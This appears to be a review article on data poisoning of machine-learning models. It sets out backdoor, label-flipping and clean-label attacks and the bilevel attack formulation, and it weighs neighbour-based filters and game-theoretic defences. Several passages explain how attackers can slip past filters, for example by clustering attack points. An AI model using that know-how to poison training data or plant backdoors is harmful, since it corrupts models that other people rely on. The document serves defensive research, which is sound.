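# Finding poisoned training points through their neighbours, and game models of secure learning

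## Background: poisoned training data, neighbours and games

Data poisoning is the deliberate corruption of the data from which a machine-learning model learns. An attacker who cannot access the model may still supply some of its training examples by opening user accounts, tampering with sensors or posting images where a web crawler will collect them. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, dates the first known attack to 2006, against a system that generated signatures for computer worms. Open data collection has since given attackers more opportunities. Han, Atefi and colleagues (2026), in *SAGE*, cite a demonstration that an attacker could have controlled 0.01% of LAION-400M, or about 40,000 of its roughly 400 million captioned web images, by buying expired domains that the dataset still linked to.

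Two families of defences start from how a model learns. One judges each training point by the points closest to it. The other treats attacker and defender as players in a game and works out the defence from how each would respond to the other.

### How a few examples move a boundary

In supervised training, a learner receives examples, each consisting of an input *x* and a label *y*, and adjusts the model's parameters θ to minimise a loss function, which measures how badly the predictions fit the labels. For example, emails can be plotted by two measurements, with ordinary mail as blue dots at the lower left and spam as red dots at the upper right. A linear classifier separates them with a straight line. If an attacker adds a few dots labelled blue far out on the red side, no straight line can separate the two colours. The line with the lowest total loss then tilts towards the added dots,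 leaving some of the original red dots on the wrong side.

A handful of poisoned points is enough because a point far on the wrong side of the decision boundary can add as much to the training loss as many points near it. The support vector machine, a standard linear classifier, uses the hinge loss max(0, 1 − *y*θᵀ*x*), where *y* is +1 or −1 and θᵀ*x* is the model's score for the input. The loss is zero for a point well onto the correct side and grows linearly with distance on the wrong side. A point with *y*θᵀ*x* = −9 has a loss of 10, the same as the total for ten points exactly on the boundary.

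Koh, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Stronger Data Poisoning Attacks Break Data Sanitization Defenses*, draw a similar picture and add a defence. The defender removes every point outside an ellipse around its class and retrains, and the boundary returns to its original position. A filter is a rule that removes suspected points before training (much of the literature says "data sanitisation"). The rationale is that attack points resembling clean data would hardly shift the model, so an effective attacker has to put them somewhere unusual. This is plausible for a single point but much less plausible for a group of points placed together.

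### What attackers aim for

Cinà, Grosse and colleagues (2022) distinguish three aims of poisoning attacks in their survey *Wild Patterns Reloaded*, using a street-sign classifier as the example. An indiscriminate attack rotates the boundary between stop signs and speed-limit signs, which increases errors overall. A targeted attack bends the boundary only around one particular stop sign, so that the model misclassifies it. In a backdoor attack, the attacker adds a pattern, called the trigger, to some training images. The resulting model classifies ordinary signs correctly but labels any stop sign with the trigger as a speed-limit sign.

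The difference matters for detection. Khan and Abusaqer (2026), in *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning*, poisoned 5%, 10% and 20% of 8,000 training images from two standard collections, one of handwritten digits and one of clothing. Giving 20% of the digits random wrong labels cut the accuracy of logistic regression from 90.05% to 83.00%, though a random forest lost less than one percentage point. For the backdoor, they added a small white square to the corner of an image and changed its label. The backdoor worked on 96.7% to 100% of the test images with the square, while accuracy on clean digits never fell by more than 1.15 points, so anyone checking only ordinary accuracy would have missed it. The experiments used small classical models and a crude, visible trigger, so the exact figures can't be assumed to hold for large networks.

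Attackers also differ in what they alter. Label flipping changes only the labels of training points. A clean-label attack keeps the labels and changes the inputs so slightly that a person would still consider the labels correct.

Neighbour tests could in principle help against all of these attacks, but will probably work better against some than others. NIST lists filtering among the remedies for indiscriminate and backdoor attacks, and says it works better when the attacker controls a relatively large share of the data. It calls targeted attacks "notoriously challenging to defend against", though some neighbour methods are designed specifically for clean-label targeted attacks. Game models need a payoff, usually error on ordinary data, so they mainly address indiscriminate attacks. Koh and colleagues use this payoff, but most of their methods also apply to other choices of test data, including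 the few inputs a targeted attacker cares about.

### The attacker's problem in symbols

The attacker wants to choose points that damage the trained model, but the trained model depends on the points. This gives a bilevel problem, an optimisation problem whose constraint is the solution of another one. In the notation of Cinà and colleagues, leaving out a symbol for the type of model, it reads:

$$\max_{\delta \in \Delta} \; L(\mathcal{V}, \theta^{\star}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \theta^{\star} \in \arg\min_{\theta} \; \mathcal{L}(\mathcal{D} \cup \mathcal{D}_p^{\delta}, \theta)$$

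The constraint on the right describes the learner. 𝒟 is the clean training data, and 𝒟ₚ is the set of examples the attacker controls. δ is the attacker's changes to those examples, and 𝒟ₚ with the superscript δ is the changed set. The learner trains on the clean and changed sets together to get θ*, the parameters that minimise the training loss ℒ ("arg min" means the value at which the minimum occurs). The left side describes the attacker. 𝒱 is a validation set of clean examples kept out of training, and *L* is the model's loss on it. Δ is the set of permitted changes, for instance those that shift no pixel by more than a fixed amount. The attacker searches Δ for the changes that give the trained model the highest loss on the validation set.

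For a targeted attack, the attacker instead minimises *L*(𝒱, θ*) + *L*(𝒱ₜ, θ*), where 𝒱ₜ holds the target examples with the labels the attacker wants them to receive. The first term preserves ordinary accuracy, and the second produces the mistake the attacker wants. A backdoor attack has the same form, with the trigger added to the examples in 𝒱ₜ. Goldblum, Tsipras and colleagues (2020), in *Dataset Security for Machine Learning*, give a simpler version with a single target and no term for ordinary accuracy.

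Exact solutions usually require too much computation. Gulciftci and Gursoy (2025) explain in *Defending Against Beta Poisoning Attacks in Machine Learning Models* that the validation loss depends on an attack point only through the trained model, so every candidate point requires retraining the model. Attackers therefore approximate the solution or take shortcuts.

The formula also makes the generous assumption that the learner trains on everything it receives. *Stealthy Poisoning Attacks Bypass Defenses in Regression Settings* (Carnerero-Cano, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2026) states this assumption explicitly in its own version of the formula. A defender who filters the data before training changes the learner's part of the problem, and therefore the attacker's best choice.

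### Neighbours, feature space and the scoring of a filter

The *k* nearest neighbours of a training point are the *k* other training points closest to it under a chosen distance. A defender can check whether these neighbours share the point's label, or how far away they are. The *k*-nearest-neighbour filter that Koh and colleagues describe uses only distance. It scores each point by the distance to its *k*-th nearest neighbour, with *k* = 5 in their experiments, and the defender discards the points with the highest scores.

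Distances between raw inputs can mislead, because two photographs of the same dog may differ in nearly every pixel. Defenders of image classifiers therefore often measure distance in feature space, the space of a neural network's internal representations. On the way to its prediction, a network turns an image into a list of numbers (512 of them in the ResNet-18 network that Han and colleagues build on), and images with similar content tend to receive similar lists. But Han and colleagues point out that ordinary training rewards a network for making classes separable by a flat boundary rather than for placing similar examples close together, and they train their own network for closeness.

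Attackers also use feature space. Goldblum and colleagues describe the feature-collision attack, in which the attacker perturbs an image of one class until its representation lies close to that of a target from another class, with a penalty that keeps the pixels near the original. The image still looks correctly labelled to a person, but because its representation lies near the target's, training on it pushes the model towards putting the target in the wrong class.

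A filter's precision is the share of flagged points that are attack points, and its recall is the share of attack points that it flags. Recall alone is not enough to judge a filter, because one that flags every point has perfect recall. One of the tests by Gulciftci and Gursoy flags a point when the majority label among its nearest neighbours differs from the majority label in a neighbourhood twice as large. On handwritten digits with a poison rate of 20%, its recall was 1.0 and its precision 0.545. Out of every 100 training points, the test caught all 20 attack points but also flagged about 17 honest ones. Whether that is acceptable depends on how much honest data the defender can spare.

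### What the defender has to work with

Cinà and colleagues list four things a defender may have: the training data, a separate clean validation set, control of the training procedure, and access to the model's parameters. The list should also include an estimate of the poison rate, the share of the training set that consists of attack points.

Defences most often require a trusted set of clean data. Abad, Krček and colleagues (2025), in *SoK*, a review of 183 defences against backdoors, call this a standard assumption. Among the methods that Han and colleagues compare, some need 100 verified examples, others 1,000, and one takes 20% of the training data by default, or 10,000 images on the benchmark CIFAR-10. Making sure the set is clean is also difficult. Han and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 48 professional annotators missed over 86% of the attack images whose features had changed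 but whose labels had not. The same study found that five representative defences failed once less than 1% of the trusted set was itself poisoned. Han and colleagues propose a small set that includes confirmed attack points as well as clean ones, which means someone must first have identified a few attack points. On CIFAR-10, this method found at least 480 of 500 attack points in every test without a trigger, while losing less than 2% of the training data.

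The poison rate is even harder to obtain. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues review defences for regression (predicting a number instead of a class) and report that most assume the rate is known, which they call unrealistic. A defender who deletes the most suspicious 5% of points when the true rate is 10% leaves at least half of the attack in place, and one who does so when the data is clean loses only clean examples. Definitions of the rate also vary: Koh and colleagues divide the number of attack points by the number of clean points, while Carnerero-Cano and colleagues divide it by the total, so adding 100 attack points to 400 clean ones gives a rate of 25% under the first definition and 20% under the second.

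When a defence can act depends on who controls training. About 60% of the defences in the review by Abad and colleagues examine or repair a finished model, and 33% intervene during training. Few work only on the data before training, as a neighbour filter does. Abad and colleagues think this focus on finished models neglects the stages where defence is more effective.

### Players, payoffs and equilibria

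In game theory, a game consists of players, the strategies available to each, and a payoff to each player for every combination of strategies. A player can make one definite choice, called a pure strategy, or choose at random among several options with fixed probabilities, called a mixed strategy. Conitzer (2016), in *On Stackelberg Mixed Strategies*, works through a game in which one player picks a row of a table and the other picks a column, and each cell lists the row player's payoff, then the column player's.

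| | Left | Right |
|---|---|---|
| **Up** | 1, 1 | 3, 0 |
| **Down** | 0, 0 | 2, 1 |

Suppose both players choose at the same time. Up gives the row player a higher payoff than Down whatever the column player does (1 instead of 0 if the column player chooses Left, and 3 instead of 2 if Right). The column player can work this out and so chooses Left, the better reply to Up. Up and Left form a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies from which neither player gains by changing alone, and each player gets 1.

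If the row player instead commits first to Down, visibly and irrevocably, the column player's best reply is Right, and the row player gets 2. An announcement alone would not work, because the column player knows that the row player would gain by switching back to Up. A Stackelberg equilibrium is the outcome when a leader commits first, anticipating the follower's best response.

Randomising helps the leader further. If the leader plays Up with probability *p*, the follower expects *p* from Left and 1 − *p* from Right, and so replies Right as long as *p* is below one half. The leader then expects 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*, which approaches 2.5. At exactly one half the follower is indifferent. *Pure or Unstable* (2026) sets out the two conventions for such ties. A strong Stackelberg equilibrium resolves them in the leader's favour, and a weak one against the leader. The choice of convention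 hardly matters here, because the leader can play Up with probability just under one half and still expect almost 2.5. However, the follower must see only the probabilities and not the result of the draw, because once the follower knows the result, the leader can expect no more than 2. A defender who randomises between a strict and a lenient filter likewise has to keep the day's draw secret, even if the odds are public.

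A game is zero-sum when one player's gain is always the other's loss. Koh and colleagues model poisoning this way, with test error as the attacker's gain and the defender's loss. In finite two-player zero-sum games, von Neumann's minimax theorem applies when players can mix strategies, meaning choose among them at random. The highest expected payoff one player can guarantee then equals the lowest to which the other can hold that player. Conitzer notes that the leader's Stackelberg and Nash strategies coincide in these games, so the order of moves doesn't matter with mixed strategies, though it can matter a great deal if players are limited to pure ones. Real attackers may not be playing a zero-sum game. Carnerero-Cano and colleagues describe attackers who do less damage to lower the risk of detection, since a defender who notices the attack may discard the whole training set.

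Outside zero-sum games, a modeller has to choose which equilibrium describes the situation. Korzhyk, Yin and colleagues (2014) studied this choice for airport police and air marshals in *Stackelberg vs. Nash in Security Games*. The Stackelberg model is suitable if the attacker can observe the defence before acting, and a simultaneous-move model is suitable otherwise. The two models also assume different knowledge. In the Stackelberg model, the defender moves first and must know the attacker's payoffs, while the attacker only needs to observe the defender's strategy. Models of learning differ in who moves first, and in the bilevel problem above the attacker does.

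### Why the two approaches belong together

If a neighbour test uses a fixed rule, an attacker can work out which poisoned points it will miss. For example, one filter scores each point by the distance to its fifth nearest neighbour. If the attacker puts six points in the same spot, each has five neighbours at distance zero and gets the lowest possible score, however far the group is from everything else. Koh and colleagues built attacks based partly on this idea that got past a range of common filters.

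The obvious repair is to treat crowding as suspicious. Gulciftci and Gursoy flagged points whose neighbours are unusually close, and reached perfect precision and recall on two image collections. But they tested this rule on only one attack, which produces tight clusters, and left attacks designed to evade it for later work. An attacker who knew the rule could spread the points out again. Abad and colleagues found that researchers almost never test backdoor defences against attackers who know about them. A defender who wants to choose a distance, a value of *k* or a cut-off with the attacker's response in mind has to specify what each side can do and what each stands to gain, which amounts to defining a game.

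## Comparing a point's label with its neighbours' labels

A wrongly labelled photograph of a dog usually lies among correctly labelled photographs of dogs. A defender can therefore compare each training point's label with its neighbours' labels and treat disagreement as a warning. Dey and Islam (2026), in *Space Over Statistic, Retraining Over Ranking*, trace the idea to edited nearest neighbours, an old rule for cleaning training data. Researchers have since adapted it to poisoning. Some versions correct the suspect label, some delete the point, and one ignores the point's own label.

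### Relabelling a point that its neighbours contradict

Paudice, Muñoz-González and Lupu (2018), in *Label Sanitization against Label Flipping Poisoning Attacks*, start from a guess about the attacker. Someone who wants to do as much damage as possible will flip labels far from the decision boundary, which leaves the flipped points deep inside the other class. Their procedure goes through the training set point by point:

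1. Find the point's *k* nearest neighbours by straight-line distance, leaving out the point itself.
2. Find the commonest label among those neighbours and the share of them that carry it.
3. If that share is at least a threshold η, set somewhere between 0.5 and 1, give the point the commonest label. Otherwise leave its label alone.

The defender can repeat the pass until no label changes. With *k* = 10 and η = 0.8, the defender relabels an email labelled as ordinary mail as spam if nine of its ten neighbours are spam, but keeps its label if only seven are. With two classes and η = 0.5, the threshold has no effect because the more common label always has at least half the votes, so every point takes the majority label of its neighbours. Paudice and colleagues used this setting in their main experiments.

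Paudice and colleagues tested relabelling on three small two-class problems: breast-cancer records, handwritten 1s against 7s, and spam. For each, they drew ten random splits with 100 training points and trained a linear classifier. The greedy attack tried flipping each remaining label in turn, retrained the classifier each time, kept the flip that most raised the error on held-out data, and repeated. Twenty flips multiplied the average test error by 2.8 on the cancer records, 6.0 on the digits and 4.5 on the spam. Relabelling brought the error back to about its clean level on the cancer records and the spam, and very close to it on the digits. Without an attack, relabelling made the classifier slightly worse, because it also changes some genuine labels where the classes overlap. Paudice and colleagues expected these mistakes to fall about equally on both classes and so do little harm.

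Paudice and colleagues gave the defender an advantage by choosing *k* based on performance on 100 trusted validation points, as many as there were training points. A defender with that much clean data might do nearly as well by training on it directly.

The results also depend heavily on how many labels are wrong. In *Adversarial Training for Defense Against Label Poisoning Attacks*, Bal, Cevher and Muehlebach (2025) compared the procedure with their own defence, matching the procedure's settings to the poison rate in each test. A support vector machine classified film reviews as favourable or unfavourable, using 768 numbers per review from the language model RoBERTa. With 10% of the labels flipped, accuracy was 90.1% with relabelling and 90.4% without it. With 40% flipped, relabelling lowered accuracy from 85.7% to 70.6%, probably because flipped labels had become the majority in some neighbourhoods.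 Relabelling then gives the wrong label to correctly labelled points nearby, and each further pass can spread the error. Even on clean data, relabelling lowered accuracy from 96.8% to 88.1% on a synthetic two-dimensional problem.

### Deleting a point that lies among another class

Clean-label attack points carry the right label, so a disagreement with the neighbours has to come from where the points lie. A feature-collision attack, for example, can place an altered picture of a frog among the representations of airplanes. Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, moved the vote into feature space to catch such points:

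1. Pass every training image through a neural network and record its representation at the second-to-last layer.
2. Find the image's *k* nearest neighbours among these representations.
3. Keep the image if its label is the commonest among the neighbours, or ties for commonest. Otherwise delete it.
4. Train on what is left.

Peri and colleagues ran 16 feature-collision attacks on CIFAR-10, with 50 attack points each. With *k* = 5,000, the number of images per class, the filter deleted 799 of the 800 attack points and 0.6% of the clean images. A simpler filter, which deletes the points farthest from the centre of their class, deleted only 395 of the attack points. They also ran 102 convex-polytope attacks, in which the attacker surrounds the target's representation with attack points instead of placing each one on top of it. Each attack put five points into a set of about 500 images used for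 fine-tuning (further training of an existing network). With *k* = 50, the filter deleted all 510 attack points and 4.3% of the clean images. No attack succeeded after filtering in either experiment.

Most deletions were mistakes, even though the percentages are low. The first experiment deleted 0.6% of the clean data, or about 300 clean images for every 50 attack points. The second deleted 4.3%, or about 21 clean images for every five attack points. Losing these images matters little when clean data is plentiful. A more serious problem is that in both experiments the network supplying the representations had learnt from clean data only.

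The filter found far fewer attack points in later tests. Han and colleagues ran it on CIFAR-10, again with *k* = 5,000, against three clean-label attacks with 500 attack points each. Depending on the attack and on how much it could change each pixel, the filter found on average between 19 and 219 of the 500, and 46% to 91% of the images it deleted were honest. Recall rose with the size of the change. Against bullseye polytope, an attack that keeps the target near the centre of the surrounding attack points, the filter found about 65 attack points at the smallest permitted change, 176 at the middle one and 219 at the largest. An image that has moved only a little in feature space is probably still surrounded mostly by images of its own class, so it passes the vote.

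Despite its low recall, the filter reduced the success of bullseye polytope from 95% to 100% of trials without a defence to between 0% and 20% after filtering. The filter may have deleted the points closest to the target, which would also contribute most to the attack. The results were weaker on Tiny ImageNet, a collection of 100,000 images in 200 classes. The filter found 78 of 250 attack points, and the success rate fell from 30% to 20%, or from six successes to four in 20 trials. Accuracy dropped from 61.5% to 55.8%, although the filter deleted only about 220 images. Losing 0.2% of the data seems unlikely to cause so large a drop, so something else in the training may have contributed.

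### Comparing a small neighbourhood with a larger one

A vote among a few neighbours fails when attack points with the same label sit together, because they vote for one another. Gulciftci and Gursoy had this situation in mind when they designed their Neighbourhood Class Comparison. Their opponent was Beta Poisoning, an attack that builds each attack point as a weighted mixture of ordinary examples from one class and gives it the other class's label. The mixtures all land close together near the middle of the first class. The nearest neighbours of an attack point are then mostly other attack points, while the neighbours slightly farther out are honest members of the class around them. The test looks for this change:

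1. Choose a neighbourhood size as a fraction of the training set, by default 10%.
2. Find the majority label among that many nearest neighbours.
3. Find the majority label among twice as many.
4. Flag the point if the two majorities differ.

The test ignores the point's own label. It therefore misses a single flipped point deep inside another class, because both of the point's neighbourhoods have the same majority label. The relabelling procedure would correct such a point immediately.

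On handwritten digits (4s and 6s), the test had perfect recall but a precision of only 0.545. With 200 attack points among 1,000 training points, it would flag about 367 points (200 / 0.545), 167 of them clean. Deleting all the flagged points would leave 633 of the 800 clean points, a loss of 21%. Gulciftci and Gursoy found the false alarms mostly near the decision boundary and in sparse regions, where the majority label changes with the size of the neighbourhood even without an attack. Points near the boundary are often the most important for training a classifier.

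On harder images, comparing labels caught nearly all the poisoned points but also flagged many clean ones. Recall was 0.980 and precision 0.619 on airplanes and ships from CIFAR-10. On CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, recall was 0.950 and precision 0.393, so about six in ten flagged points were clean. The distance-based tests in the same paper did much better against this attack.

Choosing the neighbourhood size is a more serious difficulty. If the 200 attack points in the example lie closer to one another than to any honest point, the nearest 199 neighbours of each are all attack points. With the default fraction, the test compares the nearest 100 neighbours with the nearest 200. All of the first group and 199 of the second are attack points, so the two majorities agree and the test flags none of them. The majorities differ only if 199 is more than half of the smaller group and less than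 half of the larger one, so the smaller group must contain between 200 and 397 points, or roughly 20% to 40% of the data. To choose a size in that range, a defender would need to know roughly how many attack points there are. Gulciftci and Gursoy reported results for the settings that gave the best detection accuracy, but a defender who doesn't know which points are attack points can't choose settings this way.

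### How many neighbours to consult

Similar arithmetic gives limits for the filter of Peri and colleagues. Suppose an attacker places *m* attack points with the label "ship" among pictures of frogs. Each has at most *m* − 1 other attack points among its *k* neighbours. If the remaining neighbours are all frogs, the frogs win the vote when

$$k - (m-1) > m-1, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad k > 2(m-1).$$

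Peri and colleagues use the slightly more cautious rule *k* > 2*m*. With *k* = 50 and 20 attack points, each attack point has at most 19 other attack points and at least 31 frogs among its neighbours, so the filter deletes it. With 30 attack points, it can have 29 other attack points and only 21 frogs among its neighbours, in which case the filter keeps it.

The value of *k* also has an upper limit. An honest frog in a class of *n* frogs has at most *n* − 1 neighbours with the same label. If all its other neighbours were ships, its label would lose the vote once *k* exceeded 2(*n* − 1). So *k* should be more than twice the number of attack points that sit together and less than about twice the size of the smallest honest class. If there are as many of these attack points as honest members of that class, no value of *k* meets both conditions. The upper limit is looser when the other neighbours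 come from several classes, because a label can then be the most common without having an absolute majority.

The experiments agreed fairly well with the calculation. With five attack points and 50 images per class, the defence became effective at around *k* = 10 and stopped every attack on all eight network designs once *k* was above 50. Test accuracy fell slightly when *k* passed 100 and sharply when it passed 200. Peri and colleagues therefore recommend a *k* of one to two times the class size, which doesn't require the defender to guess the number of attack points.

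Rare classes need separate treatment. In another test, Peri and colleagues kept *k* at 100 and removed some images of frogs, the class that the attack targeted, while leaving 50 images in every other class. The defence became less reliable when fewer than about 35 frog images remained (70% of the size of each other class), because they were too few to outvote the attack points among them. Copying the frog images until the classes were equal in size made the defence almost perfect again at every level of imbalance. However, the attack points in this test carried the label of a common class. If they had carried the rare label, the defender would have copied them too, and each copy would have been a neighbour at distance zero with a matching label.

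The choice of *k* should depend on how many attack points share a neighbourhood, which can be far fewer than the total. Dey and Islam studied an attack called FLIP, which changes 1,500 of the 50,000 labels in CIFAR-10 without touching any image. The altered labels alone teach the network a backdoor. In the version that makes it mistake trucks with a trigger for deer, 1,297 of the flips fell on the 5,000 truck images. They were scattered among the trucks, so roughly a quarter of a truck's neighbours would have a wrong label, and the correct labels would usually still be in the majority. A *k* of 200 ranked the flipped points best, far below the 3,000 that the rule would give if it counted all 1,500 flips. Dey and Islam also deleted every point whose label differed from those of most of its neighbours, then retrained the network. The backdoor then worked on 0.3% of triggered trucks with *k*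 = 500, compared with 0.7% with *k* = 200. The larger *k* also deleted more images, which may account for the difference.

At the other extreme, an attacker can choose a place with almost no honest neighbours. In *Trust Under Siege*, Lan, Demetrio and colleagues (2025) studied malware detectors trained on Android apps labelled by antivirus programs. They simulated an attack on TikTok, a harmless app, by adding slightly altered versions of it to the training data with the label "malware". Five of these, or 0.015% of the data, were enough to make three kinds of classifier mistake the real app for malware at a false-alarm rate of 1%. Few honest apps closely resemble TikTok, so the altered versions' near neighbours would mainly be one another. Lan and colleagues tried Deep *k*-NN as a countermeasure and concluded that such defences can reduce detection performance more than a production system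 can accept.

### Classes that look alike

Near a class boundary, an attacker may be able to mislabel a point without detection even if there are no other poisoned points nearby. Dey and Islam counted how many images of one class could be given another class's label when at least half of their neighbours already had that label. They found 265 dog images that could be labelled as cats, but no truck images that could be labelled as deer. The true number of undetected flips is probably higher, because images flipped to the same label also count as matching neighbours for each other when they are close together.

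The difference carried over to the trained network. Dey and Islam scored every image by the share of its 20 nearest neighbours with a different label, deleted nearly 3,000 of the highest-scoring images and retrained. The truck backdoor's success rate on triggered images fell from 99.7% to 8.6%, but the dog backdoor's fell only from 94.7% to 53.6%. A small part of that 53.6% is ordinary confusion, since a network trained on clean labels also mistakes 6.1% of the triggered dogs for cats. Scoring each image against the average of its class instead of its neighbours reduced the success rates to 0.2% for the truck backdoor and 25.7% for the dog backdoor.

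### Features that have absorbed the wrong labels

All these votes depend on distances, which depend on what the network has learnt. A network that trains on wrong labels long enough learns to reproduce them by moving the mislabelled images towards the class named on the label, so their neighbours' labels then match theirs.

Dey and Islam isolated this effect by changing only the network that supplied the features, while keeping the images, flipped labels and neighbour score the same. They measured detection by AUROC, the probability that a randomly chosen attack point looks more suspicious than a randomly chosen honest one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. For the dog backdoor, AUROC was 0.546 with features from the small network trained on the flipped labels. It was 0.967 with DINOv2, a public image network trained without labels, and 0.995 with the same small network trained on clean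 labels. A defender could not use that last version, since someone with clean labels has nothing to check, but it shows that the flipped labels caused the poor detection, not the type of network.

Li, Fan and colleagues (2026) followed the same process over time in *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model*. They fine-tuned an image model on data with wrong labels, some from careless annotators and some changed at random. After two passes through the training data, and again after 40, they counted the images for which most of the ten nearest neighbours had a different label. The figures below are percentages of the training images checked.

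| Training data | Labels actually wrong | Flagged after 2 passes | Flagged after 40 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100, clean | 0.0 | 10.0 | 0.0 |
| CIFAR-10, random errors | 20.3 | 22.3 | 8.8 |
| CIFAR-10, annotators' errors | 39.4 | 45.0 | 9.0 |
| CIFAR-10, many random errors | 58.4 | 84.9 | 25.0 |

When a fifth of the labels were wrong, the vote gave a good estimate after two passes. After 40 passes, the model had fitted almost all the wrong labels, and the vote missed most of them. The finished model was also of little help with text. On nine text-classification tests with RoBERTa, DeBERTa and Qwen3, Li and colleagues' method, which uses training gradients, had an average AUROC of 0.723, while the other scores computed from the finished model averaged between 0.53 and 0.58.

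The last row of the table shows the opposite error, since the early vote flagged far more images than had wrong labels. With 58.4% of labels wrong, only about four in ten of a typical image's neighbours are correctly labelled, so the vote also flags more than half of the correctly labelled images. The rule of Peri and colleagues would probably have done better, because the random errors were spread over nine other classes and the correct label would usually still be the most common among the neighbours. It would lose this advantage if an attacker gave all the flipped points the same label.

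A defender using a label vote should therefore take the features from a network that was not trained on the suspect labels, or at least from an early stage of training on them. The outside network also has to suit the data. DINOv2 suited CIFAR-10 well, because a nearest-neighbour classifier using its features classifies 96.3% of the images correctly. Dey and Islam tested no other dataset, and warn that useful neighbourhoods may not form for medical scans, satellite pictures or industrial inspection images.

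## Measuring the distances around a point

A label vote uses distances only to pick the neighbours. Other defences use the distances themselves to decide whether a point is suspicious. Outlier filters are based on the assumption that attack points lie far from honest data, while Gulciftci and Gursoy base their proximity test on the assumption that attack points lie unusually close together. Each assumption holds for some attacks.

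### Attack points far from the honest data

A linear classifier's loss keeps growing as a point moves further onto the wrong side of the boundary, so an attacker gains by moving each point far out. *Detection of Adversarial Training Examples in Poisoning Attacks through Anomaly Detection* (Paudice, Muñoz-González and colleagues, 2018) illustrates this with 25 training points in each of two classes and one attack point that could go anywhere in a square. The attack moved the point step by step in whichever direction raised the validation error, and the point ended at the edge of the square, well away from the unpoisoned points with the same label. The attacks in the paper only have to keep each feature at a legal value, such as a pixel brightness between 0 and 1.

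Their filter, which is separate from their relabelling procedure, needs a trusted sample:

1. Split the trusted sample by class.
2. Score each trusted point by the distance to its fifth nearest neighbour in the same class.
3. For each class, set the cut-off at a high percentile of these scores, such as the 99th.
4. Score each new training point against the trusted points of the class named on its label, and discard it if the score exceeds the cut-off.

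Because the distances are measured to trusted points, six attack points in the same spot can't lower each other's scores, as they can in the filter Koh and colleagues describe.

On a spam task with 200 training emails, 40 attack points raised the error from 11.2% to 19.5%, and the filter reduced it to 11.4%. On handwritten 1s and 7s, 160 attack points among 800 honest images raised the error from 3.7% to 39.1%, and the filter reduced it to 7.0%. In both tests, as in the relabelling experiments, the trusted sample was as large as the training set.

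Label flipping was harder to catch. Flipping spam labels at random, again at a rate of 20%, raised the error only to 18.0%, but the filter reduced it only to 14.9%. This was higher than the error that remained after filtering the optimised attack. A flipped email is still a genuine email, and where the two classes overlap, it lies close to correctly labelled examples of its new class.

Laishram and Phoha (2016) had already found attack points whose features look ordinary. They studied an attack on support vector machines that starts from honest points with flipped labels, and included the label in the distance. Their filter, *Curie*, first clusters the points by features alone, using an algorithm that finds dense regions. It then gives each point an extra coordinate, its label (0 or 1) multiplied by a weight ω, and computes the point's average squared distance to a sample of points in its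 cluster. It removes the points whose average is more than 1.645 standard deviations above the mean.

The extra coordinate adds ω² to the squared distance between two points with different labels. If 5% of a cluster consists of attack points with flipped labels, the coordinate adds an average of 0.95ω² to an attack point's score and 0.05ω² to an honest point's. When ω is large, this term outweighs the features, and Curie in effect scores each point by the share of its cluster that has a different label.

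Laishram and Phoha tested Curie on 2,500 images of 0s and 1s. Adding 125 attack points cut accuracy from 99.2% to 85.1%, and Curie restored it to 99.0%. The weight ω has to suit the scale of the data. With 50 attack points and pixel values up to 255, ω = 1 gave 94.8% accuracy, slightly worse than no filter, while values from 100 to 5,000 gave at least 99.0%. The cut-off would also fail at high poison rates. If a share *p* of the points all have the same high score and the rest all have the same low score, the high scores lie √((1 − *p*)/*p*) standard deviations above the mean. That distance falls below the cut-off of 1.645 once *p* exceeds about 27%, and Curie would then remove nothing.

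### Attack points close to one another

Beta Poisoning produces the opposite pattern. It mixes honest examples, which averages out their differences, so the mixtures crowd around the mean of the target class, the class they imitate. An equal mixture of 25 random members of a class typically lies about five times closer to the class mean than a single member does. Gulciftci and Gursoy built three distance tests on this crowding.

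The proximity test flags a point if its average distance to its nearest neighbours, by default the nearest 10% of the training set, is below a threshold. The mean-distance test computes the mean of the target class and flags any point with the other label that lies within a threshold distance of that mean. The attack points don't carry the target class's label, so they can't shift the mean. The clustering test replaces the threshold with *k*-means, a standard clustering algorithm, which divides the same distances to the mean into groups. It flags the points in the group with the smallest distances.

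All three worked almost perfectly on two-class image tasks with a poison rate of 20%. The table gives precision, then recall.

| Test | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proximity | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 0.966 |
| Mean distance | 1.000, 1.000 | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.983, 0.983 |
| Clustering | 1.000, 1.000 | 0.952, 1.000 | 1.000, 0.983 |

These scores are probably the highest the tests can reach, because Gulciftci and Gursoy again tuned the settings on the attack they were detecting and tried no attack designed to evade the tests. The proximity test worked well with thresholds between 3 and 5. Below 3 it missed attack points, and above 5 it flagged more and more honest ones.

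The mean-distance and clustering tests also require the defender to know which class the attacker is imitating. With two classes, the defender could run each test once per class, but the clustering test always flags some group, so on clean data it would delete legitimate points. The proximity test would probably delete legitimate near-duplicates, such as many copies of a popular photograph.

A defender could combine the proximity test with an outlier filter and discard points with unusually large or small distances. An attacker who knew the cut-offs could still place points just inside them, so the defender has to choose the filter's radius with the attacker's response in mind.

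### One attack that shows both patterns

Attack points can be close together but far from everything else. Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining*, found this in CLIP, a model that learns to match images with their captions. Training on poisoned data gives images with the trigger similar representations, which form a tight group away from the clean images. Whether such a point looks crowded or isolated depends on how many other attack points are in the comparison.

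Huang and colleagues compared points within random batches of 1,024. When 0.01% of all training pairs are poisoned, a batch contains 0.1 attack points on average, so an attack point's neighbours are nearly always distant clean images. As the poison rate rose, other attack points became its nearest neighbours and the distance to its *k*-th neighbour fell sharply, while the distances for clean images hardly changed.

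The method's success depends largely on searching for neighbours within small random batches. Huang and colleagues had about 2.3 million image-caption pairs, so a poisoning rate of 0.01% meant about 230 attack points. In a search of the whole dataset, an attack point's 16 nearest neighbours could all have been other attack points, making it look crowded, whereas in a small random batch it looks isolated. Batches can't help when attack points are common, since a batch of 1,024 still contains about 100 of them at a 10% poisoning rate, although Huang and colleagues report successful detection at rates of up to 10%.

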